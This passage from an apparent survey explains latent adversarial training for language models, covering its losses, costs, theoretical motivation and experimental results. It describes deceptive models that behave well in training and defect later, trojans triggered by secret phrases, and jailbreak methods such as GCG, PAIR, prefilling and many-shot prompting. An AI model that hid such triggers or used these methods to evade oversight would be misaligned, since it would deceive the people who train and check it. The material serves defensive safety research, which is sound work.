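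In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched over layers and perturbation budgets (ε) for LAT on classifiers built from language models. They chose layer 4 with ε = 1.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, layer 8 with ε = 1.5 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and layer 4 with ε = 0.5 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The ε values are not comparable across models because the models' activations differ in size. They perturbed only the last 20 tokens of the text because their test attacks add a suffix.

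The inner search took 8 steps of length ε/5. Together, these can cover 1.6 times the maximum perturbation size ε, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed region and still improve the perturbation's direction. More steps would find somewhat stronger perturbations, but each needs another forward and backward pass.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* adds one more restriction, activation clipping. The trainer finds the smallest and largest unperturbed activations in the batch and clips every perturbed value to that range. If the activations run from −2 to 5, a perturbed value of 6 becomes 5. This reduces the risk of training on states unrelated to the model's normal operation. The restriction is loose because the range covers all neurons together, so a neuron that normally stays between 0 and 0.1 could still go up to 5 if the perturbation budget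 allowed it.

As a control, the researchers trained models with random perturbations of the same size, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with images. In the text experiments, the "ordinary" adversarial training used for comparison perturbed embeddings, so none of the methods trained models on attacks made of real text.

The developer has to settle all of these choices before training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compares LAT with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. An operator can strengthen or weaken steering at any time, whereas a model trained with LAT has a fixed balance between safety and usefulness.

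### Aiming at a particular failure

Untargeted LAT uses perturbations that raise the loss on the right answer, whatever the model produces instead. For a chatbot, many of these outputs would be nonsense, and training against nonsense may do little to prevent harmful answers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore search for perturbations that push the model towards a specific bad answer.

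Their method needs a dataset of triples, each made of a prompt x, a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r. With P for the probability that the model gives to an answer, the search looks for the δ that minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid f(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(c \mid f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the harmful answer, and the second rewards a low probability for the harmless one. The trainer then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to minimise the same expression with the two answers swapped:

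$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c \mid f(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(r \mid f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.95 and a harmful answer 0.01. (These numbers are invented, and real answers have much smaller probabilities because they are many tokens long.) Without any perturbation, the defence loss is only 0.06, so more refusal training on this prompt would barely change the model. If a perturbation lowers the refusal's probability to 0.30 and raises the harmful answer's to 0.60, the defence loss rises to 2.12, which makes the prompt useful for training even though the model had already learned to refuse it without the perturbation.

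Sheshadri and colleagues generated most of the data with other models. Mistral-7B, an open language model, wrote harmful requests based on an existing list. The researchers kept those of medium length, grouped similar ones and took one from each group to make the set varied. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral trained to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the refusals.

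A developer must therefore know what the bad behaviour looks like, but does not need an input that triggers it. To remove a trojan, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues used ordinary pairs of harmless and harmful replies from a public dataset and did not need the secret phrase. However, the method cannot target a kind of harm that nobody has thought to include in the data.

The search perturbs activations only at the prompt's token positions, because the attack and the defence train on different answers to the same prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers at once typically worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread roughly evenly through the network. Each layer has its own ℓ2 budget, and the search adjusts all four perturbations together. The researchers used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks, where they also perturbed the embeddings,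 and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against trojans.

The choice of four layers seems at odds with the preference for a single early layer in untargeted LAT. The two projects used different losses, data and tests, so the results don't show which choice is better in general. A developer has to try several options, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the dataset, the layers and the perturbation size all made a noticeable difference.

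#### Preserving ordinary ability

To stop the model from refusing everything, the total loss again includes a term for benign requests, which the trainer computes without any perturbation:

$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{defence}} + L_{\text{benign}}.$$

Sheshadri and colleagues used two versions of this term, both with ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. For Llama 2, the term raised the probability of the dataset's own answers. For Llama 3, it penalised the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the original model's predictions and those of the model being trained.

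The KL version generally preserved ability better, probably because a capable model may already give better answers than the dataset contains, so training it to copy the dataset would make it worse. The KL version avoids this by keeping the model close to its own earlier predictions.

The same method works with other training losses. To remove trojans, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the probabilities above with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one answer over another, measured relative to a frozen copy of itself. The attack makes the model prefer the harmful answer, and the update makes it prefer the harmless one. To make a model forget a body of text, they searched for perturbations that help the model predict that text, then trained the model to give the text a lower probability under those perturbations.

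Training could be unstable, and it was important to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle numerical errors carefully. The researchers also tried combining LAT with R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, but this was so unstable that they left it for later work.

### Perturbing only the embeddings

If the split comes right after the embedding lookup, LAT becomes embedding-space adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues developed two algorithms for this. Both use 10 inner steps and give each prompt token its own ℓ2 budget, set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. For the three 7-billion-parameter models they trained with the first algorithm, ε was between 0.05 and 0.075.

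The first algorithm, CAT, uses a targeted attack and a loss with the same three parts. The safe answer is always the same short refusal, and the training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. CAT's attack only raises the probability of the harmful answer, while Sheshadri and colleagues' attack also lowers the probability of the safe one.

The losses also differ in how they push the model away from the harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues minimise −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the harmful answer. When P falls from 0.01 to 0.001, this term drops by only 0.009, so it has little effect once the harmful answer is unlikely. CAT minimises log P, which drops by 2.3 over the same range and has no lower limit. The model can therefore keep reducing its loss by making an already unlikely answer less likely, even if this worsens its other behaviour.

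Early CAT models overfit in this way and stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues fixed this with cut-offs that make further reductions in a term count for almost nothing once it is low enough. They could not find a model that was both robust and useful when they used −log(1 − P). Sheshadri and colleagues got useful models with it, so the better choice probably depends on the other settings.

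The second algorithm, CAPO, needs no ordinary training data. For a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ, it measures how much the model in training has shifted towards the safe answer compared with a frozen original:

$$h = \log\frac{P_{\theta}(y \mid x+\delta)}{P_{0}(y \mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{P_{\theta}(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{P_{0}(\hat y \mid x)}$$

Here δ is the perturbation of the prompt's embeddings, and P₀ comes from the frozen model. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one under attack should be about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which keeps the model from drifting towards refusing everything. The frozen model is given only the clean prompt, because attacking its input too made training unstable in trials with DPO.

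To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues stored the original weights at reduced precision and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices.

### The cost of the search

Xhonneux and colleagues counted every forward and backward pass in a full training run. The last column follows from their formulas.

| Method | Weight updates | Total passes | Share spent on the search |
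|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 165,632,000 | 99% |
| CAPO | 360 | 552,960 | 83% |
| CAT | 780 | 234,000 | 53% |

By this count, R2D2 takes about 300 times as much computation as CAPO and 700 times as much as CAT. CAPO takes more than CAT despite needing fewer updates because all the examples in its batches are harmful and it attacks every one, while CAT attacks only about one in eight. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single inner step as large as the whole perturbation budget, which reduces the computation for the attack search by a factor of ten. On the one small model they tested this way, robustness to GCG improved about as much as with ten steps.

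Targeted LAT takes about as much compute as embedding-space training. By Sheshadri and colleagues' count, adding attacks to refusal training multiplied the number of passes by 9, whether the attacks targeted only the embeddings or also four internal layers. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training alone. Each LAT run took less than 12 hours on a single GPU.

These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because GPUs can process many of GCG's candidate prompts in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT, compared with more than 700 times as many passes.

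The gap also depends on how R2D2 is set up. In He and colleagues' experiments, it needed only 5 to 22 times as much arithmetic per training step as LAT. Their version attacks 200 examples, adds the results to a pool, and then makes 200 weight updates from that pool, so it computes an average of one new attack per update. The version whose computation Xhonneux and colleagues counted works on 32 attacks at every update and tests four times as many candidate swaps in each round of the search. Latent search needs less computation in every comparison, but a developer who can reuse old attacks is unlikely to reduce computation by a factor of hundreds by switching to it.

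### Making latent training cheaper

Refusal-feature adversarial training, which Yu, Do and colleagues proposed in 2024, omits LAT's inner search. It relies on the finding that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. The trainer estimates this direction by averaging the activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. On some of the harmful training prompts, the trainer then removes the part of the activations that lies along this direction and trains the model to refuse anyway. This imitates a successful jailbreak using only a simple projection. However, the model trains against only one kind of internal change, while the search in LAT can use any direction within a limit on the size of the change.

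He and colleagues keep the search but reduce the computation needed for it and for updating the weights. They work with language-model classifiers, such as spam filters. They estimate that the search's 8 inner steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT, so even a search that required no computation would leave about a third of the total.

For the weight updates, they freeze the whole model and train a small module that corrects the activations at one layer. The module picks out 64 directions and replaces the activations' components along them with newly computed values, leaving the rest untouched. For an activation vector h, it returns

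$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where the rows of R are the 64 directions, Rh gives the old components along them, and Wh + b gives the new ones. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this means training 0.0066% as many parameters as the model contains.

The module sits at or after the layer where the attack enters, so that it can remove the perturbation. It also has to correct more than the last token, even though the classifier reads its answer from there. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, and He and colleagues prove that perturbations at those tokens can still reach the output. They therefore apply the module to the last 120 positions in their main experiments.

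To save time, the trainer searches for the perturbation on a pruned copy of the model, called a surrogate. It first uses a small set of clean examples to score each neuron in the feed-forward blocks. The score is the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, so a high score means that the neuron is active and that changing it would affect the loss. The surrogate leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter of these neurons. The trainer then applies the perturbation to the full model and uses the resulting loss to update the module.

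This works only while the surrogate is similar enough to the full model that the perturbations most harmful to the surrogate also harm the full model. In a test on Pythia, pruning a quarter of the neurons reduced robustness slightly, but pruning half removed most of the protection.

Together, the two changes reduced arithmetic per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT on all the weights, ranging from 16% for Llama to 41% for Qwen. Most of the classifiers were somewhat less robust than with LAT on all the weights. Memory use fell much more than arithmetic, by 57% to 74%, so the method should appeal most to developers whose hardware would otherwise not have enough memory for the training run.

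## The argument that latent attacks generalise better

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal states, which an outside attacker cannot set directly, so it is not obvious why it should help against attacks that arrive as text or images. The argument that it should help comes from work on the harder problem of stopping an advanced AI system from ever behaving dangerously, even in situations its developers cannot create during training.

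### Failures that testing cannot trigger

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed treating acceptable behaviour separately from good performance. An acceptable model may make honest mistakes or do nothing useful, but must never do certain things, such as deceive its operators. One way to enforce this is to train an adversary to look for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and to penalise the model for that behaviour.

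Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) explains why rewarding acceptable behaviour during ordinary training may not be enough. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on all m training steps and is then deployed for n steps. If every failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), and deployment situations come from the same distribution as training situations, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in deployment is n/(m + n + 1). After a million training steps without an unacceptable action, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps and 50% for the next million.

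A deceptive model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. Training and deployment almost always differ, and such a model would look for the differences. It might infer from the date in a document that training is over.

Christiano's example of a failure that no adversary can trigger uses RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two unknown primes. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains those primes. Checking them takes one multiplication, but no known computer can find them. An adversary could understand the rule perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone publishes the primes after the model is in use, the model will misbehave on any input that contains them.

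### Describing an input instead of finding it

Christiano proposes relaxing the adversary's task. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input.

He sets two requirements. A model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to easily find one on which it doesn't, if any exist. These requirements conflict because broader descriptions make the adversary's search easier, but no model can pass if the adversary may propose "any situation in which the model wants to kill everyone".

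Hubinger handles this by weighting each description α by how likely it is to come true in use:

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

If there is a 2% chance that the model will see the factors and a 99% chance that it would then misbehave, the estimated risk is about 2%. The murderous description no longer needs a special rule, because for a good model its first factor is tiny. (The estimate is too low when no single description covers all the failures.)

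The overseer still has to estimate the second factor without running the model on such an input. Hubinger therefore concludes that the approach depends on transparency tools that show how a model would behave in situations nobody can create. It also requires a capable model whose acceptability the overseer can verify, which he considers the hardest condition to meet.

### Changing the activations directly

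In 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed latent adversarial training as a form of relaxed adversarial training that needs less understanding of the model. An adversary, the Surgeon, edits the activations of the model being trained, the Agent. If the Agent contains a switch that turns on when the factors of RSA-2048 appear in the input, the Surgeon can flip the switch without knowing the factors. The edited activations act as the pseudo-input, so the trainer can run the rest of the network to see what the Agent would do instead of having to predict it.

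This shortcut drops the estimate of how likely the situation is, so limits on the Surgeon's edits have to replace it. An unrestricted Surgeon could make any model fail, for instance by editing the last layer to force the Agent to output any word. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, limiting the size of its edits, and letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. Later methods kept the limit on size but usually let the search change every activation at the chosen layer and token positions.

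The case for expecting this training to work on unforeseen attacks has four premises:

1. Every attack on the input changes the activations in some way, so a large enough latent search covers it.
2. Failures that are hard to trigger through the input are easier to reach through the activations, because activations encode concepts.
3. Defending against activations that no input can produce does not cost too much.
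4. Training removes the cause of the failure and does not merely block the perturbations tried.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations are two numbers, a and b, which are both 0 on an ordinary prompt. The model gives a harmful answer when 2a + 3b exceeds 1.5. Attack A moves the activations by (1, 0), which raises the sum to 2. Attack B moves them by (0, 0.6), which raises it to 1.8, so both attacks succeed. Training can change the weights 2 and 3 but not the threshold of 1.5.

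Training on attack A alone can solve the problem by setting the first weight to zero. Attack B doesn't use that weight, so it still scores 1.8.

Latent training with a budget of 1 requires the model to withstand every move of length 1. The worst move points in the direction of the weight vector, and its score equals that vector's length, √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.61. Training must reduce this length to 1.5, and the smallest change that does so multiplies both weights by 0.416. Attack B can then score at most 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, whatever direction the new weights point in, so it fails even though training did not include it.

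A third attack, C, moves the activations by (0, 4). The upper bound on its score is 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is high enough that the attack may still succeed.

The same score may also be useful. Suppose the model explains a chemical hazard in detail when the score is above 1, and a student's safety question moves the activations by (0.3, 0.2).

| | Weights | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Student's question |
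|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 3) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 12.00 | 1.20 |
| After training on A alone | (0, 3) | 0.00 | 1.80 | 12.00 | 0.60 |
| After latent training | (0.83, 1.25) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 4.99 | 0.50 |

Latent training stops attack B but also pushes the student's question below the level that gets a detailed answer. If training could instead raise the threshold for harmful answers to 3.7, it would block the same attacks without weakening the useful signal. How much latent training degrades useful answers therefore depends on whether the model can separate the two uses of the score.

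### Whether a latent search covers input attacks

The first premise is true in principle. If an attack changes the input x to x′, adding the perturbation δ = f(x′) − f(x) to the activations f(x) has the same effect, because the rest of the network receives the same activations either way. In Dai and colleagues' terms, a large enough latent budget turns an unforeseen attack into a foreseen one.

But the latent budget has to be large enough to contain the input attack. In the small network used earlier to illustrate LAT, moving the input by 0.3 moves the activations by about 0.34, so the latent budget of 0.3 did not quite contain the input attack. That budget did contain a more damaging perturbation, but this doesn't guarantee protection in a network with thousands of dimensions. A role-play prompt that replaces most of the words in a request could move the activations much further than a budget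 chosen to preserve the model's usefulness would allow.

In language models, a GCG suffix lengthens the prompt, so a latent attack on the original prompt has no activations to perturb at the added positions. The trainer has to supply those positions, for example by including extra tokens in the training text.

The other complication is that, by layer 4, attention has already carried information from the prompt into the activations at the answer's token positions. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's positions, which leaves the answer's activations at that layer as they would be without an attack. Such a perturbation cannot reproduce every input attack exactly, however large it is. Embedding attacks avoid the problem because a token's embedding doesn't depend on the other tokens.

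Training may not protect against an attack even when the attack is within the budget, because the inner search may miss the worst perturbation. The worst perturbation is easy to find in the two-dimensional example, where the score is linear. In a deep network, a search of a few gradient steps may keep finding the same kind of failure and miss others within the budget.

### Whether hidden failures are easier to reach

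A model that misbehaves on seeing the factors of RSA-2048 must compute whether it has seen them, and the result must affect what it does next. Christiano gives a further reason to expect this check to run during training. Gradient descent makes a part of the network capable only by using it on the training data. If a model competently pursues the wrong goal, that failure should therefore depend on parts that also run in training, including the check for the factors, which comes out negative each time.

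Refusal-feature adversarial training also supports the premise, because removing a single direction from the activations has an effect like that of a jailbreak that could take a long search to find in text.

But the perturbation has to enter at the right depth. Before the model multiplies the two candidate factors, the perturbation still has to supply the correct ones, whereas after the multiplication it only has to change the result of the check. Close to the output, it can force harmful text whether or not the model contains a hidden rule. A developer who doesn't know about the rule cannot pick the right layer, which is one reason to perturb several at once.

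A gradient search also needs the loss to respond to small changes. If a switch has no effect until its activation passes some distant threshold, the gradient before that threshold is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. A search that tries large random changes might find the switch, but would be unlikely to in a layer with thousands of activations. Continuity alone therefore doesn't make activation space easier to search. The space also contains many bad states unrelated to the failure the developer is worried about.

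The premise is weakest for a model that hides its reasoning, because it could scramble the check across many activations so that no small change to them means "the factors are present". Jermyn thought this unlikely in models that are not actively trying to deceive. He also thought latent adversarial training would come too late once a model had become robustly deceptive, so he recommended using it from the start of training.

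### The cost of defending impossible states

Latent training can make a model less useful while guarding against a failure that could never happen. In the two-dimensional example, if real inputs never change a and never raise b above 0.4, the highest possible score is 1.2, so the original weights are already safe. Latent training would still cut the second weight from 3 to 1.25 and weaken every useful signal that depends on it.

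Some activations that look dangerous are necessary. For example, a model that helps someone negotiate may need to represent what a dishonest opponent would do. A latent attack could make the model use this representation in its own plans, and training against that attack might make the model worse at predicting dishonest people.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured how much usefulness models lost when trained with CAT, the embedding-space method that Xhonneux and colleagues introduced. They tested GCG on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts per jailbreak prompt, and reported the share of attempts that succeeded. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means it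 judged the answers equally good on average.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after CAT | Win rate before | Win rate after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

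The attacks became less successful on all six models, but the win rate fell by 14 to 75 points. Mistral lost most of its usefulness, so the third premise does not hold for every model and setting.

Defending impossible states is not the only cause of these losses, because CAT can also overfit to making harmful answers unlikely. Fu and Wang guarded against this with looser cut-offs than Xhonneux and colleagues had used, intending to preserve more usefulness. Isolating the effect of the impossible states would require comparing training on all perturbations within a budget with training only on those that real text can produce. Finding the latter takes a compute-intensive search, which latent methods are designed to avoid.

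### Whether training removes the cause

In the two-dimensional example, latent training weakened the rule that produces harmful answers but did not remove it, so attack C still worked. Training can also leave the rule unchanged and move the ordinary activations further from the danger zone, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the small network used earlier to illustrate LAT.

The objective rewards any change that makes perturbations within the budget harmless. For the RSA-2048 model, training could delete the hidden rule, raise the switch's threshold above what the budget allows, or move the check into a form that the search cannot reach. All three changes lower the training loss, but the factors would still trigger the failure after either of the last two.

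A model could come to hide a rule in this way without any ability to monitor or control its own activations, because gradient descent changes the weights regardless. If scrambling the check reduces the loss more easily than deleting it, training may scramble it.

Deletion might still be the easier change, especially if the rule does nothing useful on the training data and the search keeps finding it. Repeated training is less reassuring when the search finds only some of the failures. Christiano raised this concern about transparency tools, where many rounds of selection may remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. The same could happen with a latent search, and a low loss on latent attacks would not reveal it.

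### A theory of embedding attacks

Fu and Wang present the first theoretical analysis of why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against attacks on the input. They study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N examples, each pairing an input x with a label y, and a query whose label the model has to predict. Every label is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. For instance, after the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the right answer for the query 5 is 10.

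The model has one attention layer, without the non-linear step that real transformers use. An embedding matrix multiplies each input before it reaches this layer. During training, the attacker may move the embedding of every example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead moves each of the last M inputs by up to ρ before the embedding step.

The proof needs several assumptions. The inputs and the hidden weights follow normal distributions, the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, and the attention layer starts from a particular symmetric set of weights. The adversarial loss is too hard to minimise exactly, so Fu and Wang replace it with a simpler expression that is always at least as large. For a model that minimises this expression, they prove that the average worst-case error R satisfies

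$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O notation omits constant factors. If σ_min is 1 and the embedding matrix stays the same, raising ε from 1 to 2 raises the denominator from 2 to 17, so the first term shrinks by a factor of 8.5.

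Fu and Wang say this explains why training against embedding attacks protects against input attacks. But lowering an upper bound on the error does not necessarily lower the error itself. The bound falls as ε rises even when ρ = 0 and there is no attack, yet stronger adversarial training can make predictions on clean prompts worse.

Their formula for the trained model shows how this happens. Take one-dimensional inputs with a variance of 1, a long prompt, and an embedding that multiplies each input by s. The formula then reduces to the ordinary estimate times s²/(s² + ε²). With s = ε = 1, the model halves every answer. Suppose the correct answer is 2:

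| Attack on the prompt | Estimate without adversarial training | Error | Estimate with ε = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers the ordinary estimate by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowers the ordinary estimate by 6 | −4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Adversarial training helps against the strong attack and hurts in the other two cases. As in the example with attacks A, B and C, the model becomes more robust by responding less to its input, which also loses some of the useful signal. With a very large ε, it would output zero for every input.

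The bound also does not fix the size of the embedding matrix. Doubling both ε and all the singular values leaves the first term unchanged, so a larger ε improves the bound only if the embeddings do not grow with it. A model can pass a latent test by enlarging its activations for the same reason.

Making the singular values more equal can reduce the ratio in the bound. With ε = 1, singular values of 3 and 1 give a ratio of (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41, while 2 and 2 give 32/17, or about 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. On Llama 2, the penalty reduced GCG's success from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in the win rate. On Vicuna, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

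These results only weakly support the theory, because the new version also put one-fifth as much weight on the safety part of the loss. That change alone could explain some of the recovered usefulness. Varying the penalty strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen, which Fu and Wang attribute to how their optimiser rescales gradients.

To connect the theory to text, they point out that one can write a token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Looking up the token's embedding is then a matrix multiplication, as in their model. Swapping one token for another moves this list by a distance of √2, so an attacker with ρ = √2 could make any swap.

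However, such lists do not follow a normal distribution, so the theorem does not apply to them. Its loss also measures numerical error rather than harm, and its attacker cannot change the query or the labels, while a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request. It therefore proves nothing about token attacks on a real language model. The lower GCG success rates on the six trained models are more direct evidence that protection carries over from embeddings to tokens.

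## What experiments with latent adversarial training found

Researchers have tested latent adversarial training on image classifiers, text classifiers and chatbots of up to 9 billion parameters. The models usually became more resistant to kinds of attack not included in training. They lost anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their usefulness, and different groups have reported opposite results for the same method on the same model.

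### Untargeted training on three tasks

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* covers the widest range of tasks. In each experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on data that contained trojans. They then fine-tuned it on clean data, which contained no triggers, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random latent perturbations. They tested the resulting model on clean data, on the trojans and on attacks it had not been trained on.

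To compare the methods, the researchers plotted each checkpoint's clean performance against its robust performance and kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both. These checkpoints form a frontier, and the area under it summarises how good the trade-offs are.

The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight trojans, each of which made the network output a randomly chosen wrong label. Four had a 64 × 64 pixel patch as the trigger, and four had a natural feature that already appeared in some photographs. For the new attacks, the researchers used 18 methods from Kaufmann and colleagues' suite and left out the standard norm-bounded ones. These attacks test robustness to new methods with the same goal, while the trojans test robustness to a new kind of failure.

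Every checkpoint on the frontiers came from LAT. The increase in area from LAT was 68% larger than the increase from adversarial training for the new attacks, 68% larger for patch trojans and 1.5% larger for natural-feature trojans. A 68% larger increase means that LAT added 1.68 units of area for every unit that adversarial training added.

The baseline may also have been weak. In the LAT study, most checkpoints from most runs of adversarial training were less robust to the new attacks than the network was before that training. But in Kaufmann and colleagues' own tests, adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more robust to such attacks. The results don't conflict, because some runs in the LAT study also improved. However, that study fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, which may be too little for adversarial training to work well.

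The gains on text classification were much smaller. The task was to detect injuries in Ziegler and colleagues' stories, and each trojan was a short passage with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data. One passage, in which a robot doctor heals the reader, was labelled as describing an injury. The new attacks were the examples that Ziegler and colleagues' contractors wrote by hand, so this test also covered new methods with the same goal.

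LAT increased the area by 1.1% more than embedding-space training on these attacks and by 1.0% more on the trojans. It helped mainly at checkpoints that balanced clean and robust performance, and the other methods produced some of the points on the frontier. An advantage of 1% could easily come from the choice of layer, which the researchers based partly on scores on human-written attacks.

The text-generation experiments fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples from either Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data or BeaverTails. They added eight trojans, each a keyword such as "alpha" followed by a nonsensical sentence, and then trained the model on desirable examples only. A successful defence should make the model less likely to produce undesirable and trojan text, measured as a higher loss on that text.

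On BeaverTails, LAT gave better trade-offs than embedding-space training for forgetting undesirable text. On the Anthropic data, all the methods gave roughly the same trade-offs, probably because the desirable and undesirable examples were so similar. In the trojan tests, LAT did better on the Anthropic data and embedding-space training did better on BeaverTails, even though the trojans were identical. The BeaverTails trojan test was the only experiment in which ordinary adversarial training clearly won.

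Some runs made the trojans stronger. With certain settings and stopping times, the loss on trojan text fell during the clean training, so the model became more likely to produce the planted sentences. This happened with LAT, embedding attacks and random perturbations, so the search for harmful perturbations cannot be the only cause. A developer who didn't know the trigger would not notice, because performance on ordinary text could still look good.

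The researchers found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and harder to configure. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and no jailbreaks.

### Targeted training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues did test jailbreaks, using perturbations aimed at specific harmful answers. They started from refusal training and added attacks on the embeddings and internal layers. Besides GCG, they tested:

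- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers
- prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the target's reply
- AutoPrompt, an older gradient-based search over tokens
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, here combined with GCG

None of these attacks was used in training, so they test robustness to new methods. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over three training runs.

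| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but adding the attacks reversed this. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

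These figures don't show how much the internal layers contributed, because no Llama 3 model was trained on embedding attacks alone. On Llama 2, training on embedding attacks alone reduced every jailbreak's success rate to 4.3% or less, from between 8% and 28%. The average success rate over the five jailbreaks was 2.0%, compared with 3.4% for R2D2. Adding latent attacks gave the best average, but there was little left to improve. It also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 0.622 to 0.586.

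R2D2 did best against GCG, the attack it trains on, which succeeded 0.7% of the time. LAT equalled or beat R2D2 on every other measure and used far less computation.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared perturbations aimed at a particular harmful answer with untargeted ones that only stopped the model from refusing. The model trained with untargeted perturbations was about as robust to most jailbreaks as the one trained with targeted perturbations, but much less robust to prefilling and GCG. It also lost less general ability.

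The success rates depend on which grader scores the answers. For the original Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time according to one automated grader and 54.0% according to another, although both ranked the defences similarly. After reading answers themselves, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" counted by the stricter grader were false. They also found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presents a request for weapon-making instructions as a question about school history.

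### Removing a trojan without its trigger

To study trojans, Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models from a public competition. Each refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The researchers used DPO to train the models to prefer harmless replies, with and without latent attacks. They did not use the secret phrases in training. A separate model then scored replies to prompts containing the phrases, giving safer replies higher scores.

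| Secret phrase | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |

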